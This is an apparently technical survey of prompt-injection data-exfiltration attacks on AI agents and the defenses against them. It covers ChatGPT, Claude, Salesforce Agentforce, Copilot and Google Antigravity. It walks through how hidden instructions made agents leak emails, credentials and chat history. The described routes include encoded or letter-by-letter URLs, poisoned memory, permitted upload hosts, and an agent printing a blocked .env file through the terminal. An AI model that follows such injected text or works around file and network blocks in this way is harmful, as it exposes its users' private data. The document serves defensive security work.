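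The demonstration sent out the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain login codes, and The Next Web notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes. The same method could reach calendar entries and any indexed file the user had permission to open.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* rates SearchLeak critical on the company's own scale, gives it a base score of 6.5, and records no exploitation. The Next Web attributes the modest score to the click the attack requires. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a score of 7.5 and attributes it to NVD, but The Next Web reports that NVD's entry matched Microsoft's 6.5. Either score seems to overstate how much less dangerous SearchLeak is than EchoLeak, which scored 9.3, because people routinely click genuine Microsoft links. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, and customers again had nothing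 to install.

Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the consumer version, Copilot Personal, in an attack it called Reprompt. The Next Web dates that report to August 2025 and the patch to January 2026. Varonis writes that it was surprised the technique also worked in the enterprise product, where it expected more protection.

### ForcedLeak and Salesforce's Trusted URLs

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer and sales records. A company can put a Salesforce form on its public website, and whatever a visitor enters becomes a sales record called a lead. The security firm Noma found that a visitor could hide an instruction in the form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that lead, the agent followed the instruction, collected email addresses from the company's leads and put them into the address of an image. Noma named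 the flaw ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.4.

Salesforce's CSP should have blocked the image, but it still permitted `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, anyone could have bought it for $5. Willison recounts that the researchers registered the domain and showed lead data arriving in their server logs. Because they owned a permitted host, they didn't need a service like Teams or Bing to forward the request. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying that the leak "would have been impossible" without a way around the CSP.

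A CSP lists domains by name, so the browser continues to allow a listed domain after its owner changes, until someone deletes the entry. Operators therefore need to know who owns each listed domain and when its registration expires. The public accounts of ForcedLeak describe the researchers' demonstration and report no attack on a customer. The domain was still for sale when Noma found it, so nobody else could have been using it to collect data at that time.

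Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain, corrected its CSP, and on 8 September began enforcing an allowlist called Trusted URLs for its Agentforce and Einstein AI services. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators must list every external domain their agents need, and agents cannot generate or call any other external address.

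This goes further than correcting the CSP because it applies to links as well as images and acts on the agent's output before it reaches a browser. Salesforce also requires administrators to select at least one CSP or browser-permission directive for each trusted URL they add, so they can allow a site for one kind of content without allowing it for every kind.

The protection an allowlist gives still depends on which addresses people add to it. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* says that this newer assistant redacts all web addresses until an administrator adds the company's outside sources, and gives the address of Google Docs as an example. Google serves Forms from the same host, so an administrator who adds the host to let staff open documents may also be permitting forms that collect data. PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers to avoid wildcard entries,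 which permit every subdomain, and to disallow images unless an agent needs them.

### Why one permissive entry defeats the list

The browser enforced the CSP correctly in all of these attacks. A CSP controls which hosts the browser may contact, but not what those hosts do with the request. If even one of 29 permitted hosts will fetch any address it receives, the page can in effect send data to any public server. Varonis advises security teams to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exfiltration route during audits.

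That audit is difficult in a company as large as Microsoft, where the people who maintain Copilot's policy presumably don't run Bing or Teams. An engineer who adds a fetching function to one of those services can weaken Copilot without touching its CSP, and may not know that the CSP lists the service. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak in May 2025, but a year later a permitted Microsoft service could still carry data out of Copilot, so fixing each service after a researcher finds it doesn't solve the general problem.

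Shorter allowlists help, and Reddy and Gujral recommend permitting only the application's own hosts, with no wildcards. A CSP entry can also include a path, so a policy could permit a folder of thumbnails on a search engine's site without permitting its image-search function. This restriction can be bypassed because browsers ignore the path after a redirect. If a page in the permitted folder redirects to the image-search function, the browser will follow it. The safest choice is probably a dedicated host that only serves stored pictures, has no code for fetching anything, and keeps its logs away from outsiders. Moving every icon and logo to such a host is tedious, but it leaves far less to audit than a list of general-purpose services.

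### Link previews in messaging applications

A web page's CSP doesn't help when an agent works through a messaging application, because the application requests the preview outside that page. Network controls on the agent can also miss the request. If the operator has allowed the agent to contact Telegram, its message goes through normally, and the connection to the attacker's server starts elsewhere. EchoLeak involved a similar feature in Teams, which Reddy and Gujral describe as a preview service.

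Security researcher Johann Rehberger pointed out this risk in 2024. Willison (2024) relays the warning and the remedy for Slack in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. A program that posts a message can set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false` so that Slack doesn't fetch the links in that message.

In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people often control through chat, was vulnerable by default when used with Telegram. An injected instruction could make the agent reply with a link containing private data. Telegram's link preview then requested that link without the user clicking it. PromptArmor's test site received a name and an API key (a password for software) this way.

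The remedy is again a setting, `linkPreview: false`, which the user adds to the `telegram` object under `channels` in OpenClaw's configuration file, `openclaw.json`. PromptArmor says its test site then no longer receives the data. Users who never hear about the setting keep the exposed default. Even with previews off, the link stays in the chat, and clicking it would still send the data.

PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer preview settings for individual chats or channels. That seems reasonable, since previews are useful between people and the danger comes from having an agent in the chat that strangers can instruct. (Previews can also bring in hostile instructions, which the Silent Egress experiment tested.) Agent developers can already remove untrusted links before the agent posts its reply. This protects users in any messaging application and also prevents them from clicking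 the links, but the software must then classify addresses as safe or unsafe.

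## Checking the exact address: link safety in ChatGPT and Claude

A list of permitted hosts fails if one of those hosts forwards data or lets strangers read its logs. OpenAI and Anthropic use a narrower test for ChatGPT and Claude. Their software checks the whole web address and where it came from, so the model can't open an address it has just composed from private data.

### ChatGPT's first check

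In April 2023 Johann Rehberger, who later warned about link previews, told OpenAI that an injected instruction could make ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's conversation. He recounts the history in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI had no bug-bounty programme at the time, and he found little interest there in fixing the flaw. Bing Chat had the same flaw, and Microsoft blocked the images with a Content Security Policy (CSP) in May 2023.

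OpenAI introduced its first check that December. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT web page sent each image's address to an OpenAI service called `url_safe` and didn't load the image if the service returned "false". OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed. He could find no reason why the address for "a" passed and the one for "d" didn't. Nine working addresses are enough to spell out any text made of letters and digits, because two requests in a row give 81 combinations and an attacker needs only 36.

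Rehberger later discovered that `url_safe` trusted some entire domains, including `windows.net`, where Microsoft rents storage to anyone who opens an account. He opened an account, made ChatGPT load an image from it, and read details of the user's earlier chats in its access log. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that he reported this and other bypasses in October 2024, and that some still worked when he published in 2025. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, which stopped this attack. As in ForcedLeak, the attacker controlled a permitted address and needed no other service to forward the data.

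### ShadowLeak and the ban on altering addresses

The `url_safe` check covered images. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which browses for up to half an hour and then writes a report, opened pages with a separate tool on OpenAI's servers. The security company Radware reports in *ShadowLeak* that it saw no comparable restriction on that tool.

Radware's test used a Gmail account connected to Deep Research. An email with hidden instructions made the agent look up an employee's name and home address in the mailbox, then open a page on Radware's server with those details in the URL. The user only had to ask for research on the day's emails. OpenAI's servers made the request, so the employer's network filters and browser policies could not block it.

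The model at first refused plain requests to send the data, and in some later attempts it opened the page but left out the personal details. Radware succeeded when it had the model convert the details to Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string a person can't read at a glance. Radware reports success in every repeated test after that. In March 2026 OpenAI published part of what appears to be the same email and gave a success rate of 50%. Radware had submitted more than one variant, which may explain the difference. Either rate is bad. It is hard to protect an address by searching it for private data, because the software would have to recognise the data in every form a model can write, including encodings such as Base64.

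Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that, to prevent such leaks, OpenAI let ChatGPT open links exactly as it had received them but no longer let it add anything to them.

### ZombieAgent

On 26 September, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around that ban. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email supplies a ready-made address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. ChatGPT opens them in the order that spells out the private data. The ban did not stop this because it controlled what ChatGPT could write into an address, and ChatGPT never alters these addresses. To preserve the order, Babo also made a numbered version of each address for every position in the text, so ten positions took 360 addresses for the letters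 and digits.

Babo also made the attack persist. ChatGPT's memory carries facts from one chat to the next, and its connectors link it to services such as Gmail. OpenAI had blocked memory in chats that used a connector, but Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A file that the user shared once could therefore plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email whenever the user sent a message. Radware also changed a medical history stored in memory so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, which no address check would catch because nothing is leaked.

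OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens links from emails only under certain conditions, for instance if the link appears in a well-known public index.

### The public-index check

Six weeks after that fix, OpenAI published the general design in a blog post and a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. It later called the mechanism Safe Url. The procedure is short:

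1. A crawler, which is a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When the agent is about to open a page or load an image automatically, the software looks for the complete address in the crawler's records.
3. If the records contain exactly that address, the request goes ahead.
4. If they don't, the software either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

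As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it in.

The design works because the crawler has no access to the conversation. Suppose it has recorded `library.example/search?q=tide+tables`. If an injected instruction makes the agent replace "tide tables" with a client's name, the new address almost certainly isn't in the records, so the check blocks it. The same happens if the agent encodes the name first, a trick that worked in ShadowLeak.

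OpenAI considered a list of reputable sites but rejected it, partly because a trusted site can redirect a request to an untrusted one. A forwarding link containing private data would pass a check on the site's name but fail an exact comparison, because the crawler has never seen that link. OpenAI also objected that people visit far more sites than any such list could hold. Users would learn to click through frequent warnings about harmless pages. Rehberger's rented storage on `windows.net` is another argument against such lists, and I think it is a stronger one than the annoyance of frequent warnings.

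The warning is probably the weakest part of the design. It says that the link isn't verified and may share conversation data with a third party, and it lets the user copy or open the link. Willison relays an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests in a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for automated approval at the time, and a coding command is different from a link, but the figure is low enough that I would not rely on people reading the dialog. The index at least makes the dialog appear less often.

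OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or injected instructions.

### Claude's web_fetch rule

Claude opens pages with `web_fetch`, a tool Anthropic released to developers in September 2025. Willison (2025) found its approach to safety particularly interesting. Anthropic's software checks whether the exact address has already appeared in the conversation from a permitted source, such as the user's message or a result from Claude's web search, rather than relying on an index of the public web.

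Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, describes the tool's limits as of early 2026. Claude could not fetch an address that it had made up, or one that came from a program it had run in Anthropic's code sandbox. Without the second restriction, Claude could write a program that prints any address and then fetch it. The tool rejected addresses longer than 250 characters. Developers could also restrict it to certain domains or cap the number of fetches. Anthropic warned that some risk remained and advised against using the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted input.

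The same documentation also listed pages that `web_fetch` had already retrieved as a permitted source of addresses. This helps Claude read a multi-page manual, but it also lets whoever wrote the first page decide which addresses Claude may open next.

Ayush Paul exploited this in an attack he disclosed in July 2026. Willison (2026) describes a website that told Claude it had to identify its user and could do so only by following links one letter at a time. Each link led to a page with links for the next letter. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, using what it remembered from earlier chats, and the site logged every step. The site showed these instructions only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude's, so a person who opened the same link to check it would not have seen them.

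Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping `web_fetch` from following links in the pages it fetches. The tool can still open addresses from the user or from search.

The fix makes Claude less useful for multi-page documents, since it can't open the next page unless a search returns it or the user supplies its address. In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb suggests, as a compromise, letting Claude follow links on any domain the user has named in the conversation. Claude could then read multi-page manuals again, but the protection would fail if the user pasted a link to the attacker's own site, and it is very common for people to paste a link into these tools and ask for a summary.

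Neither Willison nor dyb discusses whether Anthropic made the same change for developers who use `web_fetch` in their own applications. The early-2026 documentation also permitted addresses from "client-side tool results", meaning whatever the developer's own tools return. If one of those tools reads email, a stranger's message could supply the permitted addresses, which is how ZombieAgent worked. A developer whose tools read email should probably restrict the domains too.

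ChatGPT's index would have stopped Paul's version of the attack. According to dyb, each of his pages offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, and each link extended the address by one character. Covering every possible ten-character name would take 27¹⁰ addresses, or about 206 trillion, and no crawler will have recorded them all. A flat set needs only 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and Rehberger points out that anyone with a larger blog probably already has 36 pages in the index that could be used this way.

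### How much the choice of a link can carry

The amount that leaks this way can be worked out. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the agent may open any of N addresses and the attacker can see which one it opened, a single request carries at most

log₂ N bits.

For N = 36 this is about 5.2 bits, enough to encode one letter or digit. Paul's 27 links gave about 4.75 bits per request, and dyb estimates that the attack took about 30 requests and leaked roughly 143 bits.

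An agent that can write its own addresses can leak data much faster than one limited to a fixed list. If an address can be up to 250 characters long, the agent might have 200 left after the site's name. If it fills those with letters and digits, one request carries more than 1,000 bits. Permitting only 36 fixed addresses therefore slows the leak by a factor of about 200.

That is a large improvement for long documents but a small one for short secrets. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so four requests are enough to reveal it, since they can distinguish 36⁴ = 1,679,616 values. An attacker needs one request to learn whether a firm is about to buy another company, and two to identify that company from a list of 1,000.

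These figures are upper limits. They assume that the attacker can read the logs for all N addresses and decided in advance what each one stands for, that the model follows this code without mistakes, and that every request reaches the server. They also assume that the attacker learns nothing from the timing or absence of requests, and that every possible value of the secret is equally likely. Real names and sentences are more predictable, so a clever code could send them in fewer requests.

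Now suppose the agent can fetch each of the 36 addresses only once. If it fetches all of them and the attacker sees the order, there are 36! possible orders (36 × 35 × … × 1), which gives log₂(36!), or about 138 bits. If the agent may also stop early, and the attacker can tell that it has stopped, the limit rises by about 1.4 bits. If the attacker can't see the order, they learn only whether each address was fetched, which allows 2³⁶ combinations, or 36 bits.

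| What the attacker can see | Most that 36 addresses can carry | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 5.2 bits | One letter or digit |
| *k* requests, including repeats, in order | 5.2 × *k* bits | Text of any length, given enough requests |
| All 36 addresses once each, in order | 138 bits | About 26 random letters and digits |
| Which of the 36 the agent fetched, but no order | 36 bits | A ten-digit phone number |

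### Caching and single visits

Rehberger proposes two ways to tighten ChatGPT's check. OpenAI could cache each page, keeping a copy for a few minutes and using it if the agent requests the page again, or it could forbid the agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. Either way, the attacker's server receives only the first request for each address, so its log is limited to the last two rows of the table.

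This would disrupt simple spelling. If an agent tried to send "anna" with one address per letter, the server would receive requests only for "a" and "n". But a planned code can get around the restriction. Four different addresses in a visible order can still distinguish 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 values, so a login code still takes four requests. The model would have to convert the code into an arrangement of links, which is harder than spelling and more error-prone. I would guess that the proposals help more in practice than you would expect from the arithmetic, at least until an attacker uses an agent that can run a program to do the conversion.

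Babo's numbered addresses get around both proposals without any conversion. They never repeat, because each position in the text has its own set, and the order of arrival doesn't matter. But they require many addresses. Under the public-index check, an attacker would need 36 recorded pages for every character, or 720 for a 20-character password. That is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive, since Rehberger thinks a vocabulary of thousands of indexed pages is possible. With 1,000 pages, each visited at most once, the limits rise to 1,000 bits without using the order of visits and about 8,500 with it.

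Neither proposal would have worked against Paul's site, because every link there was new and the last address in a chain contained the whole name. Claude's tool already cached pages to save time, according to Anthropic's documentation, but caching doesn't help when the agent never requests the same page twice.

Both proposals also protect only for a limited time, because a cached copy expires and a ban on repeat visits resets with each session. Babo's instruction in ChatGPT's memory reappeared in every new chat, so a similar attack could send a little more data each time.

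Limiting the number of requests helps limit a leak, because adding more addresses increases the leak only slowly. With five requests, 36 addresses can carry about 26 bits and 1,000 addresses about 50. Rehberger suggested a similar limit in December 2023, when he asked OpenAI to display no more than a handful of images per answer. Anthropic lets developers limit the number of `web_fetch` requests, but the documentation gave no default. A low limit is workable for images but would hinder a research agent that has to read dozens of pages. Even five requests could leak a login code, since 26 bits is enough to encode one.

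The agent could also avoid live requests by reading only copies that the crawler had stored earlier, so the attacker's server would receive nothing during the conversation. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode goes partway by limiting outbound requests. Willison takes the mode's existence to imply that the default settings don't robustly stop a determined attacker.

### Getting every product to use the check

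Rehberger's last real-world concern about OpenAI's design is that some of the company's developers may not know the check exists and could build features that skip it, as Vercel's Prodia component skipped the SDK's guard.

OpenAI's record supports him. The 2023 check ran inside the ChatGPT web page, so the iPhone app remained vulnerable to the original attack. Rehberger recommended at the time that OpenAI run the check on its servers, where one implementation would cover every app. He later found it missing from the Mac app as well. ShadowLeak then worked through a browsing tool that had no equivalent check, although OpenAI had been applying one to images for a year and a half.

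According to OpenAI, by March 2026 Safe Url covered page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, where the agent can build and use small applications, similarly run those applications in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. Coverage is much broader than in 2023, but OpenAI has to add each new feature that can contact the outside world.

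Developers who build on a company's models can't assume that they get the protections of its chat product. *The Framing Gap* (2026), an August preprint, tested instructions hidden in web content and tool results that told a model to send out a secret. The model leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it through the API, the interface for developers. In ChatGPT, it leaked in none of 48 valid trials, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The researchers could not see inside the product and don't attribute the difference to a particular mechanism, so Safe Url may or may not be the reason. A developer who connects the API model to a mailbox and a plain download function has to add the address check, because the model doesn't include one.

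## Code sandboxes with permitted domains: Claude Cowork and Google Antigravity

An address check covers only the tools that call it, so an agent that can run code can bypass it by writing a program that makes its own connections. The limits then have to apply to the running program, as they do in a code sandbox.

### What a code sandbox isolates

The operating system, or a layer beneath it, enforces a sandbox's limits on files, processes and network access, so those limits apply to any command the model runs and any program that command starts.

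Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company uses different sandboxes for different products. The chat service Claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works on a developer's own computer and relies on sandboxing features of macOS and Linux. The desktop agent Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. The VM can access only the folders the user shares with it. Anthropic gave Cowork a stricter boundary because office workers often can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

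A sandbox needs both file isolation and network isolation, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). A program that can reach any server can send out every file it can read, including the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. If a program can write anywhere, it can give itself network access, for example by adding a line to the user's terminal startup script. That line would later run outside the sandbox with all the user's rights.

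In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested what happens without these limits by tricking a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and sent them to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had pasted the instructions, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the connection.

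By default, Claude Code's sandbox provides only the network half of that protection. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder but can read almost the whole computer, including cloud credentials and login keys, until someone adds those locations to a deny list. Until then, keeping those files secret depends on the network rules, and one permitted domain that accepts uploads from strangers could be enough to leak them.

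### The outbound proxy

A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The command gives the proxy a hostname, such as `pypi.org`, and the proxy checks it against an allowlist, which starts empty. If the host is listed, the proxy forwards the connection. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user, or refuses the connection if an administrator has chosen that setting.

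Anthropic built the sandbox partly because users were approving about 93% of permission prompts and had stopped reading them. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, since commands that stay inside its limits no longer need approval. The remaining prompts matter more, because approving a host also permits it for future commands.

The proxy can read little of a connection beyond the host name. With `https`, encryption hides the rest of the address, the credentials and the content, and Anthropic's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt them. The proxy also relies on the program inside the sandbox for the host name, and Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to exploit this to reach unlisted hosts. Network filters in other products have flaws too. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported one in Vercel Sandbox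 that Vercel had not yet patched.

Some of an agent's tools also run outside the sandbox. Claude Code sandboxes shell commands and the programs they start, but its built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the VM, so the agent couldn't respond to the user if the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop out of the VM and left code execution inside.

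Web fetching also runs outside the VM. Anthropic says in its government edition documentation that the desktop app applies the network allowlist separately when such a tool runs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that web search and web fetch in Cowork bypass the network controls entirely. The two accounts may concern different editions, but locking down the VM's network doesn't necessarily take the agent offline.

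### The upload flaw in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days later, describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a document found online. The document looks like a guide to property work but contains an instruction in tiny white text. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude follows the instruction and uploads a loan estimate to an attacker's account without asking for approval. The estimate includes financial figures and partial social security numbers.

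The VM blocked almost every outside domain but had to permit `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's servers. The same domain offers the Files API, which stores a file in the account whose API key is sent with the request. The hidden text supplied the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was permitted, and the attacker could then ask Claude about the file's contents.

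PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The stronger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records through the same route in a different test, so a stronger model would not have been a reliable fix.

Anthropic already knew about the route because Rehberger had found it in Claude.ai's code sandbox and reported it on 25 October 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On 30 October the company told him that this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope.

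Rehberger had objected to the classification: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He seems right in this case. Claude often refused his injected instructions, and he had to keep rewriting them until they worked, but the network configuration left the route open. The default setting was also called "Package managers only", which most users would take to mean that code could only download software packages.

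### Claude.ai, and what Anthropic has fixed

In March 2026 Oasis Security reported the same weakness in Claude.ai as part of a longer attack. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a link that opened a new chat with a harmless-looking request already typed in and further instructions hidden. If the user pressed Enter, Claude searched earlier conversations for something sensitive and uploaded it to the attacker's account. The attack worked on a default account with no connected apps.

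Luz (2026) explains in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* that he first considered sending the stolen text to the model as an ordinary message under the attacker's key. The attacker couldn't have retrieved the text that way, because Anthropic doesn't show account holders the messages sent with their keys. The Files API keeps the file in the attacker's account, where the attacker can have Claude read it out. A domain allowlist can't permit the message function and block the file function, since both use the same host name.

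Anthropic says it has closed the route in Cowork. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported on 16 January that the company had acknowledged the risk and was updating the VM. Anthropic later added a second proxy, inside the VM, that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests carrying the token that Anthropic issued to that VM for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key.

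It is less clear whether all the flaws in Claude.ai have been fixed. When Luz published, Anthropic had fixed the hidden text in links, and the remaining issues were "currently being addressed". That wording remained after an update on 27 May. A later report, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, says Anthropic has fixed the redirect that disguised the malicious link. It says version 1.1.2321 of Claude Desktop also fixed a flaw that submitted a prompt without the user pressing Enter. But it describes the upload route in the present tense and mentions no fix for it.

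Anthropic's account of the new proxy covers only Cowork, so it is prudent to treat the Claude.ai route as open until the company confirms a fix. Organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can remove that route by turning off network access for code, which according to Anthropic leaves Claude with only the software packages already installed.

A separate flaw let code escape Cowork's VM. According to OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), a machine-written summary from July, researchers at Accomplish AI escaped the VM on macOS and reached login keys and cloud credentials on the host computer. About 500,000 users were exposed before Anthropic addressed the flaw. Anthropic had blamed the earlier upload flaw on its own custom proxy and called the hypervisor, the software that runs the VM, dependable. That may be correct for the upload flaw, but the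 escape is a reason not to assume the VM will always contain the code it runs.

### Google Antigravity

Google's Antigravity is a code editor with built-in agents, released in November 2025. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, from the same month, demonstrates an attack in which a developer asks the agent to follow an integration guide from the web. Hidden text in the guide makes the agent collect code and credentials, put them in a URL and open that URL in Antigravity's browser.

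The default allowlist for Antigravity's browser included `webhook.site`, a public service that gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent to that address. Developers use such services to test software, which may be why Google listed it. An attacker who uses it does not need a forwarding service like the one in EchoLeak.

Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes another layer, a denylist of dangerous hosts on Google's servers. The browser refuses to open a page if it can't reach the denylist service, which is a sensible default. But the denylist is unlikely to include a legitimate testing service.

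The credentials were in a file called `.env`, which developers commonly use for passwords and keys. The developer had added it to `.gitignore`, a list of files to leave out of the shared code, and Antigravity's default setting barred the agent from reading files on that list. The setting blocked the agent's file-reading tool, but the agent then printed the file with an ordinary terminal command, which the setting didn't cover.

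A sandbox can avoid this mismatch by enforcing one rule for every program that tries to open the file. When a user forbids Claude Code from reading a file, Claude Code also adds that rule to the sandbox's configuration, so terminal commands in the sandbox can't open the file either. This only works while the sandbox is running. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

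Antigravity had a similar gap in its stricter Secure Mode. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security found a tool call that bypassed Secure Mode's checks and let an attacker run code. Google received a report of the flaw on 6 January 2026 and patched it on 28 February.

Removing `webhook.site` from the list would have stopped PromptArmor's demonstration but not every leak. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes a tool that opened web addresses without asking the user, and a way to leak data through images, as in chat applications. Rehberger had reported both weaknesses to the makers of Windsurf, the editor whose code Google licensed for Antigravity, in May 2025.

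PromptArmor did not report its findings privately, because Google already warned users about data exfiltration when they first opened the editor. Google also publicly listed the problem as a known issue that it was working to fix. It is unclear whether the default list has changed. Agentpedia, an unofficial guide and a weak source for this, still told users in spring 2026 to remove the entry. In June, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) reported another leak from Antigravity, involving images in the chat.

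### A domain name does not identify an account

An allowlist entry names a server that millions of customers may share. Another part of the request determines which customer receives the data, and a filter that checks only host names ignores that part.

| Permitted host | What selects the recipient | Would a download-only rule stop the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | The API key sent with the request | Yes, because the Files API needs an upload |
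| `webhook.site` | The address the attacker created there | No |
| `docs.google.com` | The form named in the address | No |
| `github.com` | The repository named in the address | Yes, for pushing code to it |

The Google entry comes from a leak in the email application Superhuman, fixed in January 2026. Willison traces it to a CSP, an allowlist applied in the browser, that permitted images from `docs.google.com`, where Google Forms stores data sent in a URL. Allowlists for code sandboxes have the same flaw when they permit a domain that can store leaked data.

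Anthropic says it used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations and now thinks of each entry as granting access to every function the domain offers. This is a better way to review a list, but it takes much longer. For example, anyone who permits `github.com` so that an agent can download a library also has to consider that anybody can create a repository there.

### Binding requests to the user's account

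Rehberger suggested in October 2025 that Claude's sandbox should be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The new Cowork proxy does roughly that. Anthropic put it inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. The servers would accept a stranger's valid API key, and only the VM has the information needed to detect that the key didn't come with the session.

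The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch an outside address. Without that rule, a request with the right token could still make the server forward the data, much as Teams did in EchoLeak.

The proxy makes the sandbox somewhat less flexible, because it will refuse a second key even when a user has a good reason to use one, such as testing their own application built on Claude. Each service also identifies its customers differently, so somebody has to write and maintain a separate check for every permitted service. Because of the proxy's position, code that gained full control of the VM could presumably get around it.

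The user's own account isn't always a private destination, either, because services such as GitHub let users publish publicly. Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent on a server, therefore checks more than the account. Its proxy for git, the program developers use to record and share code, checks each request and allows the agent to push only to the branch configured for the session. But if that branch belongs to a public repository, a secret pushed there is still public.

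### Restricting methods and paths

A filter can also check more than the host name. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, lets operators of its sandboxes write rules on a request's method, path and query parameters. An operator could allow downloads from a package registry but block publishing to it, or allow one function of an API and block the rest.

As the table shows, restricting HTTP methods isn't enough. A GET request can carry data in its URL, so a host like `webhook.site` has to come off the list of permitted domains. Path rules are more precise, but one that permits legitimate uploads to the Files API would also permit PromptArmor's attack, which uses the same path with a different API key.

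The proxy has to decrypt `https` traffic before it can see the path of a request. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, its agent firewall can filter by path only after the operator turns on this decryption. The operator also has to make programs in the sandbox trust a certificate from the proxy. The proxy can then read everything in the traffic, including passwords, so a flaw in the proxy becomes more serious.

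Some programs fail behind an inspecting proxy. According to Claude Code's documentation, Mac users who run one should turn on `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, which loosens the sandbox, if certain command-line tools can't verify certificates. The other suggested workaround is to run those tools outside the sandbox. Either choice may be reasonable for one trusted tool, but every exception adds another route to check. Path rules also need updating whenever a service changes its addresses.

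### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store, so a program in the VM never has them and can't send them out. The VM gets a limited token for the session instead, and Anthropic can cancel that token without logging the user out. The git proxy works similarly. The program inside the sandbox identifies itself with a limited credential, and the proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after checking the request.

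Developers can expose API keys to sandboxed commands without noticing. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the parent program's environment variables, which are named settings that often include these keys. The `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials, but the user has to turn it on.

Some tasks also need a real credential, such as testing whether an application can reach its database. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) advises giving coding agents only non-production credentials with a spending limit. This limits the damage if an attacker steals one, but the tests may miss problems that occur only on the live system.

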